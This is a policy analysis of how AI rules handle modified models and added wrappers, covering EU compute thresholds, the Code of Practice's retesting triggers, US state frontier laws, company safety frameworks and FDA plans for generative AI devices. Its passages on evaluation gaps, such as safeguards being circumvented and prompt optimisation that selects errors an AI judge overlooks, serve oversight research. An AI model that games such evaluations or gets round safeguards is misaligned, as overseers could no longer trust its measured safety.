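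Neither list includes compute spent on serving users. A recital of the Act describes the cumulative total in terms of activities that improve a model "prior to deployment", so ordinary use almost certainly adds nothing to that total.

Running a model can take a large amount of compute. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so each token from the 500-billion-parameter model takes around 10¹² FLOP. An agent that generates 50 million tokens on a task uses 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. After 200,000 such tasks, the firm has used 10²⁵ FLOP, which equals the modification threshold, but under the guidelines it has not modified the model. If it had instead run the same tasks privately to produce training data and then fine-tuned the model on the best results, all 10²⁵ FLOP would have counted, and the compute used for fine-tuning would have pushed the total over the threshold.

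### The case for a compute test

Many firms modify models, and most of them are not AI laboratories. Requiring each of them to prove that its changes were insignificant would be expensive and would mostly concern harmless adaptations. Compute is a single number that a firm can calculate from its hardware records or the formula above, and the Commission accepts an error of 30%. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper, adds that regulators can obtain the figure early and outsiders can verify it. The paper defends compute as a way to identify models that deserve further scrutiny, which is less demanding than deciding whether a modification is significant.

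*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission on the draft, also supports using compute as the measure "for now". It argues that the amount of data would be a worse measure because data quality affects a model more than quantity does. It asks for an alternative test based on capabilities.

The rule also fits some duties better than others. Anyone who uses a third of the original compute has probably used a lot of data, which the copyright policy and data summary cover. The amount of compute used in a modification is much more weakly linked to systemic risk.

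### Small changes with large effects

The Commission bases the one-third figure on an "expectation" that so much training will change a model significantly. Even if that is right, less training might also change it significantly. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) know of no technique that can establish an upper limit on how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will arrive soon. They also note that removing knowledge or skills from a model is much easier than adding them. If the same is true of a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, the one-third rule will be least likely to cover a firm that removes safeguards.

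A modification below the threshold can also leave the documentation out of date. The original provider must document its own later training, but under the guidelines, another firm whose modification falls below the threshold normally has no such duty. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) recommends that providers and licensees settle such questions by contract.

No threshold based on training compute, however low, would cover added tools or inference compute. If the Commission lowered the threshold from a third to 1%, the agent program would still fall below it because it uses no training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU threshold with the revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging rules, and finds that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to inference compute. Ansari still considers training thresholds useful for a first selection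 of models. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) proposes regular reviews of the thresholds, which would keep that selection current but would not bring wrappers into it.

CERRE (2025) objects that thresholds based on a single measure depart from the Act's original approach, which defined AI systems in a technology-neutral way and considered the context of use. The wrapper example supports this criticism. An improvement in performance counts if it comes from training but not if it comes from an agent program, even though Davidson and colleagues found that some wrappers improved performance as much as several times the original training compute would.

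### The qualitative test

The one-third threshold is only indicative, so the test is still whether the modification significantly changed the model. The Commission's guidelines call for case-by-case assessment and do not bind courts. An authority could therefore treat a firm as a provider after a fine-tuning run that used 0.3% of the original model's training compute if the run made the model much better at, for example, designing pathogens.

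The guidelines give limited support for applying a qualitative test to firms that modify a model. The Commission expressly allows exceptions on both sides of its 10²³ threshold when deciding whether a model is general-purpose, but it gives no such exceptions for modifiers. Its shorter public explanation goes further, stating that firms become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they exceed the one-third compute threshold (European Commission). A small company that relied on that statement would have reason to feel misled if an authority later applied the qualitative test.

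The test applies to modifications of the *model*, so the agent program must count as one before its compute matters. The guidelines describe firms that modify a model "with or without integrating it into an AI system", which implies that modifying and integrating are different acts. Pacchiardi and colleagues classify prompting, scaffolding and tool use as techniques that leave the model unmodified. Sun and colleagues found that some components are hard to classify, but a program that calls an unchanged model from outside clearly does not modify it. The firm may still be the provider of an AI *system*, in which case the high-risk rules apply if the system's purpose is on the list.

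### Designation under Annex XIII

The Act has one route to systemic-risk status that mentions tools. Under it, the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if it finds that the model matches the leading ones in ability or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Digital Omnibus left both the threshold and this power in place, as the consolidated text of the European Commission's *Article 51* shows.

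Annex XIII, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the criteria. Several cover the model's properties, such as its parameters, training data, training compute and types of input and output. Others concern its reach. The Commission presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The capabilities criterion includes the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and "the tools it has access to", and the Commission has stated that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

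*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a model for designing proteins, even though it took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold. The paper's grounds are the model's advanced capabilities and its use of biological data, a type of input and output that Annex XIII names.

Designation is poorly suited to wrappers, however. It gives new duties to the model's provider but not to the firm that added the tools. The Commission must also notice the model and decide to designate it, and the extra duties begin only when the provider learns of that decision. Designation would add nothing for a model that already has systemic-risk status, such as the 3 × 10²⁵ example.

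For that model, the developer's continuous duty to assess risk is more useful. The code of practice for these models calls for developers to consider autonomous capabilities and use in agents, so a developer should test what its model can do with plausible tools. But the Commission shifts responsibility for large modifications to the firms that make them, because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how they will change systemic risk. The provider can't reasonably foresee the effect of many wrappers either, yet it remains responsible when other firms add them.

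### Measuring the change in behaviour

A more direct approach is to test the original and modified models and measure how far they differ. A study by Pacchiardi and colleagues for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, compares two ways to do this. The study is independent advice and doesn't represent the Commission's position.

In the method they prefer, testers give each model a *capability profile*, a score for each of several broad abilities such as comprehension or quantitative reasoning. The distance between the original profile *C*ₒ and the altered profile *C*ₐ is the sum of the absolute differences:

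*d* = Σ |*C*ₒ,ᵢ − *C*ₐ,ᵢ|

This measure suits repeated modifications because it adds up the differences across abilities. Suppose four rounds of training each raise a different ability by 0.4 points, and the regulator has set the limit at 1. The sum is 1.6, which exceeds the limit, while a measure that recorded only the largest single difference would stay at 0.4. The distances from each round add up exactly only if later rounds don't reverse earlier changes, so the regulator must still compare each version with the original.

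Broad profiles can miss a narrow but dangerous change. Better knowledge of one group of viruses, for example, might barely change a model's general comprehension score. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that this method would not treat a model as new just because it had improved at a few specific tasks. They consider that appropriate for deciding whether a *general-purpose* model is new, but the method is less suitable for detecting a new risk.

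The other method compares the two models' individual answers on multiple-choice tests, and testers can choose questions from a particular field. It corrects the observed rate of agreement, *c*ₒ, for the agreement *c*ₑ expected from two independent models with the same accuracy: κ = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ)/(1 − *c*ₑ). Suppose both models answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and choose the same option 85% of the time. Independent models would agree on about 65% (0.8² for shared correct answers, plus 0.2²/3 for shared mistakes), so κ is about 0.57, where 1 means identical answers. The modified model clearly behaves differently from the original, even though its accuracy is unchanged.

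Pacchiardi and colleagues leave the threshold for each method to policymakers. Testing also takes more work than counting FLOP. To reduce the burden, they suggest experiments that apply common modification techniques in varying amounts and check whether simple measures, such as compute or data used, predict the change in profile. The answer probably differs by technique, because some techniques update only a small set of added parameters and so need less compute. *The regulation of fine-tuning* proposes a hybrid legal test in which compute is one element. A regulator could, for instance, exempt small modifications unless they affect safeguards or involve a listed dangerous field, in which case it would require behavioural tests.

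Pacchiardi and colleagues leave open how much of the system outside the model such an assessment should include. The same calculation would work equally well if testers ran the original model with its new agent program and token budget, and compared the results with those from the assessed configuration. This would detect a wrapper that improves performance but not a higher refund limit, because the assistant would answer every test question exactly as before.

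## When frontier developers must test a model again

A firm can make another company's model much more capable by adding tools, an agent program or a larger token budget, without becoming the model's provider under the EU's compute rule. Whether anyone examines the new risk may then depend on when the original developer has to test its model again. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, three US state laws and developers' own safety frameworks all address this. A safety framework is a company's published policy on catastrophic risk, including the tests it will run and what it will do if a model proves dangerous.

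These rules are about large-scale harm. California's law, for example, concerns incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so the retailer's refund assistant falls far outside its scope. A better example is a security company that rents access to a model and builds an agent to search its clients' networks for weaknesses, because the same agent could be used to attack a hospital.

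### Testing with other firms' wrappers

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies to companies that provide models with systemic risk and choose to sign it. Following the Code is not conclusive proof that a company meets its duties under the AI Act. The chapter covers models, not AI systems, but under one of its recitals, developers should consider the software that others may build around a model and the computing power available when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. The glossary treats copies of a model with access to different tools as different versions, so a change of tools can create a new version even if the weights stay the same.

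Developers must carry out a full risk assessment before release, including tests with "state-of-the-art" *elicitation*, which means trying to bring out the most a model can do. The Code mentions adjusting inference compute, agent programs, tools and prompts. At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model in the scenario under study, and they must match the model's expected use, including equivalent tools and agent programs. To determine expected use, they look at products that anyone has planned or considered for the model, and at products already built on similar models if the developer knows of them and can't rule out a similar use.

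Suppose security companies already run agents on the developer's previous model with 50 million tokens per task. Testing the new model as a chatbot, or with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, would be hard to justify under the second standard. The developer couldn't be expected to copy an agent design that its owner keeps secret, but the first standard might still lead the developer to build something similar if capable attackers could do so too.

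Testers also need enough computing power for long runs, and enough time. Under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. The developer must normally also bring in independent evaluators, unless it can't find qualified ones or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The 2024 forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* warned that outsiders with shallow access could miss dangerous capabilities that users later bring out with more time and newer techniques.

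Developers were already doing some of this in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared leading companies' practices with the Code. It found reports of flexible token limits in cyber tests and of results over five attempts in tests on biological, chemical and similar weapons, though a patient attacker could make many more attempts.

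### Trigger points and report updates

The Code requires lighter tests between full assessments, at "trigger points" that a developer may define by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or affordances. *Affordances* are what a model's surroundings allow it to do, such as use a tool or control a machine. The Code sets no values, so each developer chooses its own trigger points, then describes and justifies them in its framework. A developer could, for instance, test every three months, whenever it raises the token limit tenfold, and whenever it offers a new kind of tool. Worrying results can lead to a deeper assessment or a full one.

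Each developer must also give the EU's AI Office a *model report* that explains why the model's risks are acceptable. The report must state the foreseeable conditions under which this explanation would no longer hold. If the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation, it must repeat the full assessment, reusing any parts that are still appropriate, and update the report. The Code's examples of such grounds include access to additional tools, an increase in inference compute, and a material change in how other systems use the model. None of these requires training, so this rule can cover changes that the one-third threshold can't.

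The deadline depends on who made the change.

| Situation | When the developer must update its report |
|---|---|
| The developer deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update | Before it releases the change |
| The developer learns that something else has undermined its explanation | Within a reasonable time after it becomes aware |
| Nothing in particular has happened, but the model is among the developer's most capable | At least every six months, with exceptions |

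The middle row covers the security company's agent, but applying it depends on the developer finding out about the agent. Anthropic could not reliably link its customers' separate requests into sessions, so a developer may see thousands of network scans without learning that one agent ordered them all. Another part of the Code allows for this limit and calls for developers to document how systems use their model only as far as they know.

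The six-month rule is a useful backstop, but one of its exceptions covers models whose capabilities, behavioural tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report. A developer that can't see the software its customers build around the model might conclude in good faith that nothing has changed. Developers would do better to rerun a few tests with the best agent programs available at the time before relying on that exception.

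### "Substantially modified" models in three US states

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report covers basics such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. A "large" developer, with annual revenue over $500 million, must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. The bill's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, a large developer must describe in its framework how it determines when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

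New York's RAISE Act now follows the same design. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the legislature copied the framework requirements from California's law, so large developers will presumably write their own criterion in New York too. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may adopt rules to implement the Act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The meaning of "substantially modified" would be an obvious subject for a rule.

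Illinois's SB 315, whose main addition is an outside check, also requires a report for a substantially modified model. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that SB 315 does not define "substantial."

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| New report for a substantially modified model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source of the criterion | The large developer's framework | Framework rules copied from California; state office may adopt rules | Not defined in the law |
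| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

In Illinois, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the auditor can't have any other financial interest in the developer and that the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it published. Akerman contrasts this with California and New York, which have no clear mechanism yet for verifying that developers follow their frameworks.

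Auditing compliance does not by itself strengthen a weak criterion for retesting. If a framework calls for new tests only after major retraining, the auditor could correctly find that the developer had complied, even though the security company's agent had become far more capable in the meantime.

None of the three laws expressly addresses tools that someone else adds. In New York, companies that only use others' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The three laws also do not count harm that a model causes in combination with other software as catastrophic risk if the model "did not materially contribute", as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes. This exclusion seems easy to apply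 if the model only wrote a summary of an attack, but less so if an agent's model chose the targets and ordinary hacking software did the damage.

### Models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP

California and New York apply these duties to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming high-impact capabilities. California counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. The definition does not mention computing power used to run the model for users.

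The threshold may now be too high to cover many of the most capable models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes Kaplan as writing that many used "considerably less", and cites a clarification on social media that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter on that post notes that Kaplan wrote only "most", so the largest models may have used more.

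This does not settle which Claude models the state laws cover, because Anthropic has not published a compute total for each model and may count differently from the statutes. A company that has trained even one model above the threshold is a frontier developer, but the framework and transparency reports concern its frontier *models*. The 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP model in the earlier examples would be above the EU threshold and below the American one. If many leading models fall between the two thresholds, the US laws could leave out models more capable than some they cover.

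Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes further evidence from Kaplan's post. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result. This is a stronger argument against limits based on pretraining loss than against the state laws, because California counts reinforcement learning as training compute. The case against the 10²⁶ figure rests mainly on Kaplan's disclosure that frontier models can stay below it. Kaplan has an interest in how governments regulate Anthropic, but he proposes tests of final capabilities and access to laboratories for outside evaluators, which would probably burden developers at least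 as much as counting FLOP.

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It has to consider how early and easily a company can tell whether the law covers it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria favour a compute threshold, perhaps one lower than the current level. A threshold of 10²⁵ would match the EU's and probably cover many more models. Smaller companies would still be exempt from the framework and risk assessments, which apply only above $500 million in revenue. A lower threshold would require more developers to report substantial modifications, but a customer's agent program would still not count towards it.

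### Triggers that companies set for themselves

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies. The policies include commitments to test whether models are approaching dangerous levels of capability, but they differ on how often to test.

Anthropic's policy used to require a full assessment after a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. A model trained with twice the compute and methods twice as efficient would have met that threshold. The policy also required an assessment after six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and better elicitation methods, so enough improvements in agent programs could trigger new tests without a larger training run. Version 3.0, published in 2026, introduced risk reports every three to six months.

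Under its original 2023 framework, OpenAI planned to test models at every doubling of effective compute. The 2025 version covers new frontier models and significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing one, such as major new features, if those changes mean the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies. In 2024, Google DeepMind planned to test models after a sixfold rise in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning. Its later rules rely on early-warning tests, with an alert level low enough to leave time before a model becomes dangerous. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scheduled quarterly tests in its framework, or sooner if performance rose sixfold.

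A trigger based on effective compute is precise, but a new wrapper wouldn't set it off. Testing on a fixed schedule works better for changes made by outsiders, because the developer doesn't have to notice each one, but only if the tests use up-to-date agent programs. Repeating last year's test unchanged on the same weights would give roughly the same score. OpenAI's rule addresses deployment directly but mostly covers changes OpenAI makes itself. Naver's performance trigger could detect a wrapper's effect if Naver measured performance with that wrapper running.

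Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, which is unsurprising in such a young field. Phrases in the frameworks like "may consider" and "as appropriate" make it hard to tell whether a company has kept a commitment. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation.

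### Undisclosed changes to the frameworks

A developer that sets its own trigger for retesting can also change it. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how much readers could learn about such changes from the companies' own explanations. Zhu collected the public versions of the twelve frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. A change was *material* if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequence. Zhu then looked for each material change in the changelog or announcement that the company published with the new version.

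A change was announced if a reader of that explanation would learn what had changed and in which direction. It was partially announced if the explanation only named the commitment or its general subject, and silent if the explanation gave no indication of it. The strict rate is the share of changes that were partially announced or silent, and the lenient rate counts only the silent ones. For example, Anthropic made 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0 of its policy. It announced 28, partially announced 31 and left 27 silent, so the strict rate is 58/86, or 67%, and the lenient rate is 27/86, or 31%.

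Across the eight pairs for which a company had published an explanation, the strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate 30%. The other four pairs were all xAI's, and xAI had explained none of them. Excluding new commitments, 75% of the material changes weakened, removed or relocated an existing commitment. Companies were less open about these changes. On the strict measure, 70% of them were silent, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

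Revisions repeatedly removed numbers from thresholds. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one danger level as AI that substantially accelerates AI research, such as by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. It later replaced that figure with a reference to "historical rates", while its announcement described the levels as "sharpened". Under the first wording, an outsider could at least try to check whether the pace of research had doubled.

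There are reasons for caution about the exact percentages. Claude models did much of the coding, Zhu decided the disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. Two further Claude models often disagreed with Zhu about whether an announcement was full or partial, though using their judgements on a sample moved the strict rate by only a few percentage points. The strict rate also depends on how finely a document is divided, and it falls to 49% when counted by section. An unannounced change does not show that a company meant to hide anything, since changelog writers tend to describe themes rather than every clause.

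The legal remedies don't fit this problem well. California requires a company to justify a material modification to its framework within 30 days, and Illinois has a similar rule, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU Code requires a changelog of how and why the framework changed. A company could probably write that it had "made re-testing more flexible" and give good reasons without mentioning that it had removed a fourfold trigger. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and say whether it makes the framework stricter or looser. Anthropic already publishes marked-up comparisons for most of its revisions, though not for the change to version 3.0. A list would also help Illinois's auditors, who might otherwise use only the latest text as their baseline.

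### Can a safety margin cover the worst plausible wrapper?

Developers can't test every wrapper that customers will build, so they add a safety margin to what they measured. The Code requires a margin that allows for improvements after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, and safeguards that people get around. Stelling and colleagues favour margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly, and note that better agent programs can make new safeguards necessary even if the model stays the same.

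For a capability that testers can measure on a scale, let *s* be the measured score, *g* the largest factor by which later wrappers might raise it, and *T* the score at which the model becomes too dangerous to release without further safeguards. The developer needs *s* × *g* < *T*.

Suppose a model is scored by the length of cyber task it can usually complete, and the danger level is 40 hours. A developer tests it with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, measures 2 hours and multiplies by a safety margin of 10. The result is 20 hours, so the model passes. But in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, raising the budget to 50 million tokens increased this length about sevenfold. If the same happened here and a better agent program then tripled the length, the total increase would be about 21-fold, and the model would reach about 42 hours.

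The developer would do better to test at 50 million tokens from the start. It would then measure 14 hours and need a margin only for what it had not tried. With the same allowance of three for agent programs, the estimate is again 42 hours, but the developer now knows before release that it needs more safeguards. Measurement has replaced most of the margin, but the rest is still a guess, including the assumption that the two gains multiply.

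The best evidence for the size of a margin would come from retesting old models. A developer could keep the weights of each model it released, test them again six or twelve months later with the newest agent programs, tools and budgets, and divide the new score by the one at release. The Code already lists the historical accuracy of similar assessments among the things a margin should take into account. If none of twenty retested models had gained more than fivefold, a margin of five would seem reasonable but not very secure. When none of *n* independent cases exceeds a limit, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one will is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). That is about 14% for twenty cases, and it takes 59 cases to get below 5%. Few developers have released that many comparable frontier models, and models from one company are hardly independent.

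Developers could test whether gains multiply by varying several parts of the wrapper together. Two agent programs, two sets of tools and two token budgets make eight combinations, which a large developer can afford to test. Outside teams could also spend a few weeks trying to beat the developer's score with the same weights. If they doubled it, a margin of 1.5 would be too small.

It also helps to specify whose wrapper the margin must cover. The Code's rules on protecting weights from theft describe a group of about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A developer could use the same group as its standard for misuse. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest success on the institute's hardest cyber range cost an estimated $50. At that price per run, the group could afford roughly 20,000 runs, so a test with five attempts would give little evidence of what it could achieve.

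Margins depend on tests that a dangerous model could still fail. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that companies justify releases partly by citing upper limits on risk, and that benchmarks able to provide those limits are becoming scarce. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the institute's hardest range every time, so its score there gives only a lower limit on its ability, and multiplying that score by a margin is meaningless.

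I think that would be a decisive objection to relying on margins alone, except that safeguards can keep risk acceptable when capability is already high. But margins for safeguards are even harder to estimate, because an attacker who gets around a filter may remove its whole effect at once.

A safety margin is least useful when a wrapper gives a model new access instead of more skill. If a security company connects its agent to a water plant's control system, the agent's score on cyber tasks may stay the same while the possible harm becomes much greater. The developer can only imagine scenarios involving such connections, decide which are plausible, and restrict the others through its terms of use or its software.

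The margin also has to last until the developer can act again. If customers use the model through the developer's servers, that may be six months, after which the developer can reassess the model and limit access if necessary. If the developer has published the weights, it can't recall them, so the margin would have to cover every wrapper that anyone builds for as long as people use the model. Six or twelve months of historical data can't support a margin that has to last that long.

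Developers could state their assumptions in the model report, for example that its conclusions hold for single agents with up to 50 million tokens per task and no control of physical equipment. The Code already requires developers to tell the AI Office the foreseeable conditions under which their reasoning would fail. But it requires them to publish only a summary, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the security company might never learn that its agent had gone beyond those conditions.

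## Products built on another company's generative model

A company that builds a medical device on another company's generative model knows its own prompts, tools and filters, but the supplier can change the model. The device may then give patients different advice even though its maker has changed nothing.

The FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 18, 2026) addresses this problem among others. It is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy change. The FDA also leaves open whether its existing legal powers would allow the approaches it describes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that guidance on earlier AI devices came years after a similar paper in 2019, so formal policy on generative AI could take years too.

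The FDA has little experience with devices that use generative AI. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies apply to the FDA, lists one exception, UpDoc, which the agency cleared in December 2025. But it describes UpDoc as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol. The FDA's definition of a generative AI-enabled device, given in Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), covers only devices in which generative AI is "integral" to the output or functionality, so the two counts may rest on different readings of that word.

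### What the software does and what an error would cost

The FDA's first idea is a grid for assessing risk, with one axis showing how independently the software acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions along that axis. A company's app for people with diabetes, built on a rented language model, could occupy any of the four.

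| Position on the activity axis | What the diabetes app might do |
|---|---|
| Information that directs no action | Explain how long-acting insulin works |
| Information that directs action | Tell the user to take two more units tonight |
| Action under a clinician's supervision | Send a new dose to an insulin pump once a clinician approves it |
| Fully autonomous action | Change the pump's dose by itself |

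The other axis shows how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low and advice on adjusting insulin ranks high, although both are only information. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

The app moves from the second row to the fourth if its maker connects it to the pump and omits the clinician's approval. Such a move could trigger a change rule, which would then cover added access that a compute threshold misses.

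Placing a product on the grid is harder than it looks in the table. The FDA regards directiveness as a matter of degree and would judge it by substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" might not make a dose recommendation any less directive. A conversation can also start with a general explanation and end with a specific dose, so the FDA is considering testing whole, realistic conversations.

Covington criticises the FDA for not explaining how much evidence each region of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes for devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) calls for objective criteria and worked examples. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and model developers, also warns that sharp boundaries between categories would encourage companies to design around the boundaries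 instead of the risk.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also objects to treating software as riskier merely because patients use it. It would judge risk by whether adequate safeguards apply before an output influences a clinical decision. That is a good principle, but it does not justify treating the diabetes app as lower risk, because someone who asks about a dose at home late at night may have nobody to check the answer.

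### Testing the product as patients will use it

*FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA would evaluate the finished device "as configured and intended to be deployed", not just the general-purpose model it is built on, which the FDA calls a foundation model. The baseline would therefore include the device maker's prompts, retrieved documents, filters and tools.

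Software testers usually check a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but people can phrase a question about insulin in endless ways. The FDA instead draws on how doctors are assessed, first by exams and then in supervised practice. The exam corresponds to *benchmarking*, a large set of standard tests outside patient care. Innolitics lists ten elements, and the maker would choose those that fit the device's use and risk. They include recognising emergencies, staying within the intended use when a user tries to manipulate the software, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses, and giving reliable answers when the wording changes. Refusing too many legitimate questions would also count as a failure.

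The maker would set the tests, scoring rules and pass marks in advance. The people who judge the answers should be independent of both the maker and the model's developer. Public test sets have known weaknesses, since a model may have seen the questions in training or may already score close to the maximum. The FDA is considering whether qualified third parties could maintain the test data or run some of the tests, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

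*Clinical confirmation* would follow. The least demanding method is to run the device on past patients' data. In a shadow deployment, the device works on live cases but its answers do not affect care. Other options are to test the device with actors playing patients or to have clinicians judge real cases. The most demanding is a prospective study, possibly a randomised trial. Not every device would need one. Where a question has no single right answer, the device's answer could be compared with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a "median clinician".

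This scheme has a gap concerning pass marks, which engineers normally derive from design inputs, the written requirements a device must satisfy. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, a post on the FDA Law Blog, objects that the FDA does not discuss how to write such requirements for a device whose outputs vary and may keep changing. Lenz thinks this question should arguably come before any discussion of risk or testing.

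The objection matters even more for later changes. Testers can check a requirement such as "Recommend a dose within 10% of the specialist's". It is much harder to write a requirement for how the app should answer a user who types "I feel strange tonight". Without one, testers can see that the app answers differently after an update, but they can't judge whether the new answer is acceptable.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce dislikes the comparison with doctors because "competency" suggests a general, human-like ability. It prefers tests of specific tasks, such as gathering relevant information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care. The practical difference may be small, since the FDA would also choose tests to suit the intended use.

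### Prompts, retrieval, guardrails, orchestration and the model

The FDA recognises that a device can change through its prompts, retrieval strategy (how it finds documents to consult), guardrails (filters and other limits on its behaviour), orchestration, user interface or model. The device's maker may cause the change, the model may evolve as it runs, or the model's supplier may update it. Possible responses range from recording the change in the maker's quality system to obtaining FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. A predetermined change control plan, which secures approval for listed changes in advance, is one option between these.

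The FDA has not said how makers should respond to each kind of change, and it asks the public which changes makers could handle internally. For the diabetes app, the responses might sensibly be assigned as follows.

| Change | What could go wrong | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt asks for shorter answers | Warnings about low blood sugar disappear | Rerun the safety tests and keep an internal record if the app passes |
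| The app consults a new treatment guideline | Old and new advice conflict | Retest the affected topics, under a change plan if one covers them |
| The maker removes a filter that blocks very large doses | A rare error reaches the user | Seek FDA authorisation first |
| One model call calculates the dose and another explains it | The explanation gives a different number | Repeat the benchmarking on the whole app |
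| The supplier replaces the model | Almost any behaviour shifts | Repeat the benchmarking, and possibly clinical confirmation, before switching |

For all these changes, the FDA suggests using the assessment done before sale as the baseline. The maker would run the same tests on the changed device and compare the results. This works whichever component changed and whoever changed it, so it is the paper's most useful idea for products with several suppliers. But Hall Render notes that makers may find generative AI changes hard to specify fully in a change plan.

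Repeating the tests also means grading thousands of written answers. Makers will probably use a second model, an *AI judge*, for much of this work, and the FDA would expect it to meet the same standard of independence as a human judge. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) warn against also using the judge to choose the update. A team that tries many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring one may be selecting for errors that the judge overlooks.

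Such errors are common enough to worry about. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test in which eight judge designs did little better than chance at telling a complete clinical note from the same note with a fact removed. In a paediatric study, judges with a pass-or-fail prompt passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. If a shorter prompt made the diabetes app drop its warnings, a judge like these might give the app a higher score.

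Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that the FDA does not specify what evidence should support a change selected by a judge. They propose comparing the updated version directly with the one in use, on cases not used in development and with assessors who had no role in choosing the update. Many of their sources are preprints, but the reasoning seems sound.

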